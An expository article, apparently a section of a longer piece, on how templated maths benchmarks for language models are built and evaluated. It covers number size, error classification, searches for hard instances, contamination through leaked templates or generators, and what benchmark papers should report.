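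Versions of a problem are sometimes about equally hard. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* found very similar difficulties among clones of vocabulary questions in the GRE, an American admissions test for postgraduate study. Difficulty varied more among clones of the picture puzzles in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*. Changing only the type of wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by an estimated 19.9%. Even after the analysis accounted for the puzzles' known features, unexplained differences between clones made up 35.1% of the variance in difficulty. Number puzzles fell in between. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, items from the same template mostly had similar difficulties, but a few were much harder or easier than the rest.

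Test makers therefore estimate two quantities for each family, its average difficulty and its spread. In the model that Geerlings and colleagues use,

difficulty of an item = sum of the effects of its radicals + *e*,

where *e* is a random deviation that differs from clone to clone and has a standard deviation σ. In the simplest version, a person of ability θ solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability Φ(θ − *b*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations. Suppose a family has an average difficulty of 0 and σ is 0.5. A person with an ability of 1 has an 84% chance of solving an average clone, but 69% for a clone one standard deviation harder and 93% for one that much easier. Two candidates of equal ability who receive those two clones do not sit the same test.

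If a test maker knows the average and spread of difficulty in a family precisely, new clones need no separate trial. *Analysis of Data From an Admissions Test With Item Models* (Sinharay and Johnson, 2005) describes statistics for checking how nearly equal the items from one item model are. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) distinguishes designs in which everyone sees the same incidentals from those in which each person gets a different set. Most benchmarks use the first design, giving all models the same instances. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it does not make the new versions as easy as the base problems.

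### Small and large numbers

Larger numbers can make a problem harder for a language model, though not for a person with a calculator. Longer numbers need longer calculations and are rarer in ordinary text. They also take up more *tokens*, the pieces into which text is split before the model processes it. Models split numbers differently. Qwen 2.5 splits 8762 into four single digits, while Llama 3 splits it into 876 and 2. Llama 3 keeps 762 as one token, so when it adds 8762 and 762, digits with the same place value are grouped differently in the two numbers.

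Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, directly tested the effect of number size. They turned 250 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 1,000 instances of each template with numbers from 1 to 99 and another 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. They then had a second language model rewrite each wrong solution with letters in place of numbers. If the resulting formula matched the template's answer rule, the steps were right and they counted the mistake as a calculation error. Otherwise they counted it as a reasoning error. The table shows the errors as a percentage of all solutions, averaged over six open models.

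| Numbers | Correct | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 to 99 | 68 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 to 9,999 | 36 | 45 | 19 |

Calculation errors account for most of the loss, but reasoning errors also roughly doubled, even though the steps were supposed to be the same in every version.

Yang and colleagues interpret the drop on the smaller numbers as a weakness even within GSM8K's usual range. But about half of the numbers in GSM8K have a single digit, whereas 91% of the whole numbers from 1 to 99 have two. So unless a template's conditions happen to favour small values, the "easy" set has harder sums than the original problems.

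Some reasoning errors may also have been counted as calculation errors. When Yang and colleagues checked samples by hand, the second model had faithfully rewritten 96% of the solutions with calculation errors but only 79% of those with reasoning errors. That model was given the question, and in a similar experiment described below, a model given the question tended to repair faulty logic as it rewrote a solution.

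A solution with both a reasoning error and a calculation error counts only as a reasoning error, which distorts comparisons between models. On the larger numbers, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B had nearly the same rate of calculation errors, 39.9% and 40.6%. But Llama's solutions had the right steps far more often. Among solutions with the right steps, 43% of Llama's and 68% of Mistral's contained a wrong calculation.

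One template shows how numbers can change a model's reading of a text. A washer at a laundromat costs a certain amount, a dryer costs a quarter for every few minutes, and Samantha washes many loads. With 23 loads at $50, Llama 3.1 70B multiplied the two numbers, as intended. With 8,762 loads at $5,274, it took the price as a one-time payment and counted it once. It solved 666 of the 1,000 instances with small numbers and none of those with large numbers, where 855 of its errors were reasoning errors. The large numbers made the intended reading less natural, since $5,274 is a believable price for buying a washing machine but not for using one. Yang and colleagues accepted unrealistic quantities and judged that they rarely affected the reasoning, but they probably did in this template.

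### GSM-Ranges

Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied number size in six steps. Their generator, GSM-Ranges, uses 100 GSM8K problems with only one- or two-digit whole numbers and no division. At level 1, every number changes but keeps its number of digits. At level 2, the numbers lie between 100 and 1,000, and each further level multiplies the range by ten, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In multiplications, they enlarged only one factor to keep the products manageable. Each model answered 50 versions of each problem at each level.

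GPT-4o translated each wrong solution into a short program that followed the same steps. If running the program gave the right answer, the error counted as "non-logical", meaning a wrong calculation or a miscopied number, such as 13,337,042 for 1,337,042. Otherwise it counted as logical. GPT-4o received the numbers from the problem but not its text, because with the full text it tended to correct the solution's logic. A manual check agreed with 197 of 200 classifications. The table gives both error rates in per cent.

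| Model | Logical: original | Logical: level 1 | Logical: level 6 | Non-logical: original | Non-logical: level 1 | Non-logical: level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 2 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

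Logical errors rose with number size in all the models except GPT-4o and o3-mini, which answered only 100 problems per level. Most of the rise usually occurred by level 3. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that beyond some size all numbers are equally unfamiliar to a model.

It is hard to isolate how much the way models split numbers into tokens affects these results. Among the three smallest models, Llama 3.2 3B uses tokens of up to three digits, while Gemma 2 2B and Phi 3 Mini use one token per digit. Llama had the most non-logical errors at level 6, 68.8% compared with 37.2% and 28.0% for the other two. This is consistent with grouping making long sums harder, but the three models also differ in their training, and GPT-4o groups digits too.

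Shrestha and colleagues also tested whether large numbers make a model unable to find the right steps or only less reliable at finding them. They let four models try each problem up to 48 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt had the right logic. In one attempt, Gemma 2 2B chose the right steps for 74% of problems at level 1 and 59% at level 6. With 48 attempts, the figures were 92% and 94%. This shows that the model could still find the right steps, although some successes may have been lucky because only one of up to 48 attempts had to be right.

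The reasoning model o3-mini maintained its accuracy by writing longer answers. Its average answer grew from 253 tokens on the original problems to 580 at level 6. Longer numbers take more tokens to write, which explains part of the growth, but the average was already 288 at level 1, where the new numbers had as many digits as the originals. Shrestha and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that o3-mini had learned some of the original problems during training.

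### Is a calculation error a failure to generalise?

Which versions to test depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a model correctly sets up 11 × 85 but gets 925 instead of 935, its solution supports the claim that it has learned when to multiply and when to subtract. The same solution counts against the claim that it gives correct answers for any price and quantity in the stated ranges. The second claim matters for uses such as calculating a customer's change, where the answer has to be correct.

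Calculation can also test generalisation. Multiplying two two-digit numbers on paper takes four single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. The word problem still needs one multiplication, but that multiplication has more steps. At that level of detail, longer numbers change the structure, and a model that multiplies short numbers correctly but not long ones has failed to extend a procedure. Mirzadeh and colleagues were not trying to test for that failure when they built GSM-Symbolic, so it matters that larger numbers got into it.

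The two error categories are therefore most useful when a tester reports both.

### Random draws and searches

Testing a random sample of instances estimates a model's average accuracy over the combinations that the template allows, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model fails only four of the 470 instances of the pen template, its average accuracy is 99.1%, but a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of missing all four. A search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next can find them sooner. It shows which instances the model fails, but the share of failures among the instances it tests depends on how well it searches.

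Mondorf and colleagues built such a search and named it logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). It needs a score for how badly a model does on an instance, and the score must be finer than right or wrong so that the search can detect when it is getting closer to a failure.

They start from 200 instances of a template that the model has answered correctly. While a model writes a solution, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a *hidden state*. Averaging the hidden states from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network turns each solution into a single point, and the 200 correct solutions form a cloud of points. The score of any other solution is its *Mahalanobis distance* from the centre of the cloud, which takes account of how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. In one dimension the formula is

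(value − average)² / variance.

If the correct solutions average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a solution at 16 scores 36/4 = 9.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a randomly chosen wrong solution had a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 80% of the time on GSM-Symbolic and 74% of the time on FinChain, where chance would give 50%. The model's own uncertainty about its text, a more common measure, did slightly worse than chance. Solutions at moderate distances typically contained small arithmetic errors, and those at large distances often went badly wrong.

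The search then runs in rounds. It is a *beam search*, which carries forward a small group of the best candidates, here 16, instead of only one.

1. The program changes one blank at a time in each instance of the group and keeps the results that meet the template's conditions. It adds some random instances, so that the search does not get stuck in one corner of the range.
2. It gives every new instance a cheap score based on the question alone, which avoids having the model answer them all.
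3. It picks 16 candidates, about 60% for their high cheap scores and the rest at random, because the cheap score is often wrong.
4. The model answers these, and the program computes their full distance scores.
5. The 16 instances with the highest full scores go into the next round.

The program searches up to 3,840 instances of a template over 15 rounds. On the median GSM-Symbolic template, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the instances in the group right by the sixth round.

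Mondorf and colleagues then compared all the instances the search had explored with an equal number of random ones. Relative to the original GSM8K problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 17.6% on the searched instances and 9.7% on the random ones. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B was the steadiest, with a drop of 2.3% on the searched instances.

They conclude that random sampling can overstate robustness, which is true if robustness means having no weak spots. If it means average accuracy over the template's range, random sampling measures it correctly and the search does not. The 17.6% is not a worst case either, because the explored instances include easy ones from early rounds and others that the program drew at random. More rounds or a larger group would give a different figure for the same model. The figure is mainly useful for comparing models that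 went through the same search, though the search adapts to each model, so no two models answer the same questions.

### Training on the hard instances

The searched instances were also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues split the GSM-Symbolic data by template, using 70% of the templates for training, 15% for tuning settings and 15% for testing. They took training-template instances that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly, sorted them by distance score into three equal groups, and trained a separate copy of the model on worked solutions to each group. They also took the test instances that the original model had failed and sorted them into thirds. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

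| Training instances | Whole test | Failed instances: easiest third | Failed instances: middle third | Failed instances: hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easiest third | 72.9 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 36.8 |
| Middle third | 81.1 | 75.9 | 85.7 | 53.4 |
| Hardest third | 83.0 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

The first row contains zeros because those groups include only questions the untrained model had failed. Its scores on them could only rise, and almost any change to the model would turn some failures into successes. The first column is a fairer measure because it also includes instances the model had solved and might get wrong after training. In that column, the gain from the hardest instances was 13.7 points, compared with 3.6 from the easiest. The test used about 15 templates, so the two-point gap between the middle and hardest groups may be due to chance, but the gain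 over the untrained model carried over to problems with new structures.

### QuickScope

LPDS searches for hard instances within a template, while *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) searches for hard templates in benchmarks that have very many of them. Each template fixes details such as the size of a grid or the depth of a chain of operations. In Irvine's terms, the template sets the suspected radicals, and each random draw sets the incidentals.

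A few wrong answers can make an ordinary template look hard. If a model fails half the time on each of 1,000 templates and the tester tries each one five times, about 31 will show five failures out of five. When the tester tries those 31 again, the failure rate will fall back to about half.

QuickScope keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each template, which narrows as results come in. In each round it tests the template with the highest observed failure rate and, of the rest, the one whose failure rate could still be highest. It regularly adds new templates, some at random and some that resemble earlier hard ones. Once the lower end of a template's range passes a threshold, such as 90%, QuickScope certifies the template as hard and spends the remaining budget on other templates.

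Lundy and colleagues let the method ask GPT-5.4 nano 20,000 questions per run, then retested the top templates until each had at least 200 results. On two of their three benchmarks, one of linked operations and one of grid puzzles, the top ten templates had an average failure rate above 99% on retesting, compared with below 98% for templates picked after spreading the questions evenly. The gap is small because both benchmarks contain many templates that the model nearly always fails. More importantly, the retested rates of all the top 100 templates on these two benchmarks fell inside the ranges that the program had computed beforehand.

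The templates a search finds also depend on how it scores failures. On the benchmark of linked operations, a search for the highest failure rate mostly returned long chains, 76% of them 7 to 10 operations deep. When Lundy and colleagues weighted failures by simplicity, 89% of the top 100 templates were only two or three operations deep. The two lists shared six templates. The second list is probably more useful to a developer, because it is no surprise that models fail on long chains.

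### Estimating reliability after a search

Retesting instances selected because a model failed them corrects for chance failures, but it does not make those instances typical. For example, a retest can show that a model fails one instance of the pen template 80% of the time, but not how often users will meet such an instance.

The effect of luck weakens one conclusion from GSM-Ranges. Shrestha and colleagues took the calculations that models had got wrong inside word problems at the first two levels and asked for each one again on its own. GPT-4o got half of its 40 wrong calculations from level 2 right, and the researchers concluded that models calculate better outside a story. But they retested only the failures, and a model that is equally good in both settings would also get some of those right under a new prompt. A fair test would also repeat the calculations that models had got right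 and count how many now went wrong.

A tester can still use a search to improve an estimate of average accuracy, provided that fresh random draws follow it. Suppose a search turns up many failures on the pen template, and nearly all involve 11 pens. Of the 470 valid combinations, 31 have 11 pens, or 6.6%. The tester draws new instances at random from those 31 and, separately, from the other 439. If the model fails 80% of the first group and 1% of the second, its average failure rate is

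0.066 × 80% + 0.934 × 1% = 6.2%,

and its accuracy is about 94%. The instances that the search returned might have suggested an accuracy of 20%, and a small random sample might have missed the pattern.

Even the 94% applies only to the template's mix of numbers, which favours payments of 1,000 cents, and real customers may rarely pay that amount for pens. If number size is the main radical, the tester can partly avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each range of sizes, as Shrestha and colleagues did. A shop that knows its prices can then look up the accuracy for its own range.

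## What does a templated benchmark gain and lose against a conventional dataset?

Templates let a tester control what differs between problems and generate new ones with little effort. But a templated benchmark usually covers fewer problem structures than a conventional dataset, repeats its wording, and leaves out subjects where a program can't compute or check the answers.

### Leaked instances, templates and generators

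The usual argument for templates is that they resist contamination. Memorising the answer 72 to Natalia's problem doesn't help a model when she sells 52 clips in April instead of 48. But training data can also contain the template or the *generator*, the program that fills in the templates.

| What leaked | Pen example | What the model gains | Do new numbers expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | Instance A and its answer, 80 | The answer to one problem | Yes |
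| A template | The text and answer rule, or enough instances to infer them | A method for every instance | No |
| The generator | The program that fills in this template and all the others | Practice on every template at every difficulty | No |

A template can leak even if nobody publishes it, because a few hundred instances show the fixed text and enough answers to work out the rule. A model that has learned the template this way has a correct method for any numbers the template can contain, so testing it on new numbers cannot reveal the leak.

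Even against leaked instances, a template's protection depends on how many instances it has. If a designer publishes 50 of the pen template's 470 instances, about 11% of later random draws will repeat one of them. Competition templates can be much smaller. In one template by Yao and colleagues, *x* and *y* are positive numbers with *y*³ = *x*² and (*y* − *x*)² = 4*y*², and the question asks for *x* + *y*, which is 36. Only the 4 varies. It can become 9, 16, 25 or 36, which keeps the answer whole, so a single published test with all five versions leaves no unseen ones.

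TemplateGSM, a set of problems generated from templates that GPT-4 wrote, is public at all three levels. Zhang (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, describes 7,473 templates with 1,000 problems each and links to the problems and the code that generates them. Zhang made the set mainly for training, but researchers also use it for testing, as *Reforming the Mechanism* does with 600 of its problems. If a model has trained on TemplateGSM, a high score on those 600 may only show that it knows the templates, and testing it on new instances from the public code would not rule this out.

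Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, games and other tasks, intended for both training and testing. They argue that it removes concerns about memorisation because no two instances are identical. This addresses leaked test instances, but not the possibility that a model has trained on the same generators.

Their own training experiments show that such practice does teach something general, but the amount varies and can't be measured by scores on the practised tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. Accuracy rose by between 2.0 points (cognition) and 11.7 points (algebra). After practice on the algebra, arithmetic and geometry generators, the same model's score on the MATH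 dataset rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K both gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

### Testing for each kind of leak

A designer can make leaks detectable by publishing some instances from a generator and withholding others. If a later model does better on the published ones, they have probably leaked. The test is sensitive because both groups use the same templates. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates with 50 published and 50 withheld instances each, and a model has an accuracy of 80% and a within-template correlation of 0.5. The gap between the groups has a standard error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

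This test cannot detect a leaked template, which would help equally with both groups. To detect one, the designer has to withhold whole templates. With 50 templates published and 50 withheld, the standard error of the gap rises to about 5.7 points, because one group may be harder than the other by chance. Testing an older model that cannot have seen any of the templates, and subtracting its gap, lowers the standard error to about 2.8 points if the two models' accuracies correlate at 0.9 across templates. If the generator has leaked, any withheld templates it contains have leaked too, and the designer needs problems from another source.

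A newly written conventional dataset can help reveal whether test problems have leaked into training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), people wrote GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at nearly every size. The strongest models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of those problems had leaked into their training data.

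This conclusion depends on the two sets being equally hard. A template keeps the steps the same, but GSM1k had to be matched to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. Two tests with people suggest that the matching worked. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. Others were shown sets of five problems and picked out the one from GSM1k 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

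A private dataset also stays private for only a limited time. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer, and Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Replacing GSM1k means writing another thousand problems, whereas new instances of a template take almost no work to generate.

### Breadth

A benchmark built from a hundred templates has at most a hundred problem structures, however many instances the tester draws. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to templated benchmarks when defending GSM1k, arguing that tests which only vary numbers cover "a tiny portion of the full problem space".

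A benchmark built from a small set of templates can miss uncommon problem structures. Suppose that 1% of school word problems share a particular structure. A random sample of 100 base problems has a 37% chance of missing it, while a sample of 1,205 will almost certainly include it. If only 0.1% of problems have the structure, the chances of missing it are 90% and 30% respectively. In that case, a tester with 100 templates would probably not discover that a model fails every problem of that kind.

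A templated benchmark can be large. TemplateGSM has 7,473 templates, the same as the number of training problems in GSM8K, and at least some of the templates follow Natalia's story, so GPT-4 probably based them on those problems. However, there may be fewer distinct structures than templates, because many templates may tell different stories with the same steps. Zhang reports the lengths of the texts and solutions but not the number of distinct structures.

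Designers of a templated benchmark can also decide which topics it will cover before writing any problems, as FinChain did by starting from a list of finance topics. Collectors of a conventional dataset have to work out its coverage afterwards, and may never do so.

### Problems that do not fit a template

Some problems cannot be turned into templates, and leaving them out changes what a benchmark measures. Yao and colleagues left out 7.5% of the problems in AMC23 and 18% of those in the two harder AIME tests for this reason.

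Some conventional problems probably can't be turned into templates because a template needs something to vary, and an answer that is constant, follows a formula or comes from a list with an entry for each allowed value. A question that contains no numbers has nothing to vary. Other questions depend on a coincidence. For example, a puzzle built on the fact that 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³ has no counterpart that starts with 4, because 4³ + 5³ + 6³ = 405, which is not a cube.

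Some problems have numbers that can be varied but no convenient formula for the answer. If pens cost 7 or 10 cents, the largest amount that a buyer cannot spend exactly is 7 × 10 − 7 − 10 = 53 cents, and the same formula works for any two prices with no common factor. With three prices, such as 6, 9 and 20 cents, there is no comparably simple formula, and a program has to search for the answer, 43 cents. A templated benchmark can include such problems only if its designer accepts solving programs as well as formulas.

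A templated benchmark does not always need stored answers. *ReSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating training problems, argues that many reasoning problems have several valid solutions, so checking a solution is more natural than comparing it with a single answer. For example, a guest list may allow hundreds of seating plans in which no two rivals sit together. A short program can check any plan for any guest list, so the problem makes a good template.

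A templated benchmark is limited mainly to questions whose answers a program can judge. Stojanovski and colleagues say that domains are hard to capture with generators if they need extensive knowledge or creativity, or if their answers have no fixed form. An essay question, for example, has no rule that determines its answer. A template can produce the question "In what year did this country become independent?" for many countries and take the answers from a lookup table, but each country calls for a separate fact. The questions share their wording but not a method, so a model's failure on one country is weak evidence about how it will do on another. A conventional dataset can include all these questions as long as a person can mark the answers.

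### Fixed wording

People ask the same question in many ways, but most templates use only one wording. Two studies reworded problems and kept their numbers, so they show what these templates do not measure.

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) used language models to rewrite 130 secondary-school and competition problems four times each, changing the story and the letters for the unknowns but keeping the answers the same. Of the 34 models they tested, 28 did worse on the rewritten problems, and the average loss over all 34 was 2.5 points. The largest loss was 11.5 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 lost 0.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2.

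The size of this effect is uncertain. They chose this kind of rewriting from four candidates after a trial on one problem, partly because the strongest models did worst on it, and this choice may have exaggerated the drop. Their selection rule also shaped the problems by requiring both an unknown, such as *x*, and a real-world setting. Algebra makes up 49% of the problems from the MATH dataset but only 2% of those from past competitions, of which 57% are counting and probability.

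Rewording can also change a problem by accident. In one of their originals, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4*x* more dogs or if *x* of Nate's dogs went to Denali. The equation is

(16 + 4*x*)/12 = (16 + *x*)/(12 − *x*),

and *x* = 5. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio compares her first editions with his signed copies. If Bob gives Alice *y* signed copies, she still has 16 first editions, so a literal reader would write

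(16 + 4*y*)/12 = 16/(12 − *y*),

which gives *y* = 8. The stored answer is still 5, so a model that read the new text carefully would lose the point.

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, changed both the story and the facts of GSM8K problems but kept the numbers and the answer. A problem about an infection might become one about a rumour. They applied the same method to GSM-Symbolic and tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to GSM8K.

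| Change to the problems | Average change (points) |
|---|---|
| Reworded, same facts | −1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −2.4 |
| New story and facts, same numbers | −4.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic problems with a new story and facts | −8.3 |

All 14 models did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, so new numbers lowered the scores of even models from 2025, but a new story lowered them more. A benchmark with one text per template cannot detect the effect of a new story.

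However, the figures for new stories are probably too large. Singh and colleagues first tried each variant on three other models and discarded many that all three solved. This filter removes easy variants, and stricter versions of it produced larger drops. Some variants also need extra steps. In one problem, a shopper spends all but $11 of $1,100. In a variant that models often found harder, 1% of the money is left. The solver then has to calculate that amount, so the structure is different by the definition used here.

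The checks also found a direct sign of memorisation. Models sometimes gave the stored answer to faulty variants whose numbers had changed, even though that answer should no longer have been correct. This is hard to explain unless they had memorised the original problem.

Naturally worded problems can be ambiguous. One GSM8K problem asks how much Watson earned in April from a weekly wage and a weekly bonus, without saying how many weeks to count. Models did better on a variant that specified four weeks. A designer who wants both natural language and control can write several texts that share one rule for computing the answer, and have people solve an instance of each.

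### Labour and correctness

GSM1k began with 2,108 draft problems. A second person solved each one without seeing the answer, and the project kept the 1,419 whose two answers agreed. A general quality audit reduced these to 1,375, and cutting more to match the answer sizes in GSM8K left 1,205. In total, the project discarded 43% of its drafts.

A good template takes longer to write than a single problem. *Robosourcing Educational Resources* (2022), a paper on generating exercises for students, notes that good templates for a new subject take significant manual effort. For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues had to read 1,000 questions as well as write the templates. After that, generating each new instance took almost no work.

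Templates take less labour per question than separate problems but more per structure, and the number of structures matters more for ranking models. Suppose a template takes three times as long to write and check as a single problem, so that 100 templates take as much work as 300 separate problems. At an accuracy of 80%, the 300 problems give a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The 100 templates, with 50 instances each, give 2.9 points if the within-template correlation is 0.5. The templates are worth the extra work per structure only if the tester wants to know something that the 300 problems cannot show, such as whether the numbers caused a failure.

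Language models reduce the labour of writing templates, but their output has to be checked. In TemplateGSM, a problem counts as verified if its solution code runs without errors and produces a result, which does not show that the code matches the text. In one of Zhang's examples, Emily has 15 apples, "buys 3 times more apples" and gives away 5. The solution adds 45 apples to the 15 and ends with 55. A reader who takes the phrase to mean that she now has three times as many would answer 40, and code for either reading would run. Zhang also prints the code for a problem in which second-month sales are a percentage of first-month sales, and this code rounds the final answer. With 238 air fryers in the first month and 35%, the seller would sell 83.3 in the second, and the check would accept a rounded total of 321.

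In EngTrace, about 10% of the templates that passed both automated checks and a review by language models were still faulty. At that rate, TemplateGSM would have about 750 faulty templates and 750,000 faulty problems. Its arithmetic is simpler than engineering, so its rate of faults may be lower, but the check Zhang describes would not reveal the true rate. In *ReSyn*, a language model writes both the generator and the program that checks solutions. This saves more work, but one mistake in a checker affects every instance it marks.

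### Mixed designs

A benchmark can also combine many separately written problems with a few versions of each. *GENERAL365* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) starts from 365 seed problems that need only school knowledge but long chains of reasoning. A language model drafted ten variants of each, changing the story or some of the conditions. Experts discarded the faulty ones, wrote more where too few remained, and ended with three variants of each problem, 1,095 in total.

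Under the assumptions used above, 365 seeds with four versions each give a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 for 100 templates with 50 instances each. The seed design also needs fewer than a third as many questions. But four versions are too few to show which numbers cause a model to fail, and because the variants can change several things at once, a difference in results between a seed and its variants cannot be attributed to any one change.

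Many of the seeds would also make awkward templates. In one, five strangers stand in order of age, and fifteen clues describe their ages, clothes, shoes and homes. One clue gives an adult's age, 35, as sixteen less than the other four ages combined. The task is to find the product of all possible ages of one stranger, C. C could be 12 or 35, so the answer is 420. Changing "sixteen" to "fifteen" leaves the answer at 420, but with "nineteen" C could be 13 or 35, and the answer is 455. A template would need a program that tries every arrangement of the five people, and the designer would have to look at many instances to learn which numbers change the reasoning.

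Liu and colleagues also tried to measure homogeneity, which few benchmark papers do. They used embeddings to find the most similar other problem for each problem, then asked Gemini 3 Pro to rate how alike the two solutions were, from 0 for unrelated reasoning to 5 for essentially the same reasoning. GENERAL365 averaged 2.16. Two older reasoning benchmarks, BBH and its harder successor BBEH, averaged 4.71 and 4.80, and most of their problems received a 5.

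This measure compares steps rather than words, so it reflects structure better than most of the earlier ones. But Liu and colleagues verified diversity only on the seed problems. If the variants were included, the closest match to most problems would probably be another version of the same seed, and the average similarity would be much higher. The comparison is fair for how many kinds of problem each benchmark contains, but not for how much its questions repeat one another. The ratings also depend on one model's judgement, which could be checked against human ratings of a sample.

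### Choosing a design by purpose

| Purpose | Conventional dataset | Templated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Usually better for the same labour, because every question can add a structure; stops working once models solve nearly everything | Needs hundreds of templates to separate close models; the designer can raise the difficulty |
| Diagnosing a failure | Weak, because one instance cannot separate the numbers from the structure | Strong for numbers; needs several texts per structure to isolate wording |
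| Detecting memorisation | Possible with a new private set of equal difficulty | Strong for leaked instances; needs withheld templates or an outside source for other leaks |
| Predicting performance in use | Good if the questions come from people like the intended users | Good if the tasks are few and known and a program can check the answers |

Unlike a fixed set such as GSM8K, a templated benchmark lets the tester raise the difficulty, which can greatly affect how models rank. When Stojanovski and colleagues moved from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of o3-mini fell by 72 points on code tasks and by 26 on algorithms. However, a harder setting may add steps as well as larger numbers, so scores at two settings may not measure the same thing.

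The better way to estimate performance in use depends on whether the problem structures are known in advance. A shop that wants a model to calculate change knows the structure and needs to know how often the model fails within its own price range, which it cannot measure with a conventional dataset. A company that lets customers type any question does not know the structures, so it would learn more from a few hundred real questions, perhaps with templates for the most common ones.

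### What a benchmark paper should report

A reader can judge what a score means only if the paper describes what the problems share and how they differ. For a set made from the pen template, a short table can describe both.

| What to report | Entry for the pen template |
|---|---|
| Number of templates, distinct structures and instances, and how the designer compared structures | One template; one structure, since every instance needs one multiplication and one subtraction; 470 instances |
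| What never changes | The wording, the objects and the steps |
| Allowed values and conditions, and how many combinations they leave | Prices of 5 to 95 cents, 2 to 12 pens, four possible payments; the payment must exceed the cost; 470 of 836 combinations |
| The mix of numbers that results | 44% of payments are 1,000 cents; answers run from 5 to 990 cents |
| Base problems, and any that the designer could not convert | None |
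| Accuracy at different levels of difficulty | Separate scores for one-digit and two-digit numbers of pens |
| What is public, and since when | The whole template, so anyone can generate all 470 instances |

A paper that uses more than one template should report a score for each template and a clustered standard error for the total. If the templates come from existing problems, it should compare the new numbers with the old ones, as a re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic did.

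Most of these entries apply to conventional datasets too. Researchers cannot list ranges for them, but they can label each problem's steps, count how many problems share the same steps and report how close each problem is to its nearest match. For a dataset as large as GSM8K, labelling a random sample of a few hundred problems would show how common the most frequent structures are but miss many of the rare ones, so the paper should report the sample size with the count.
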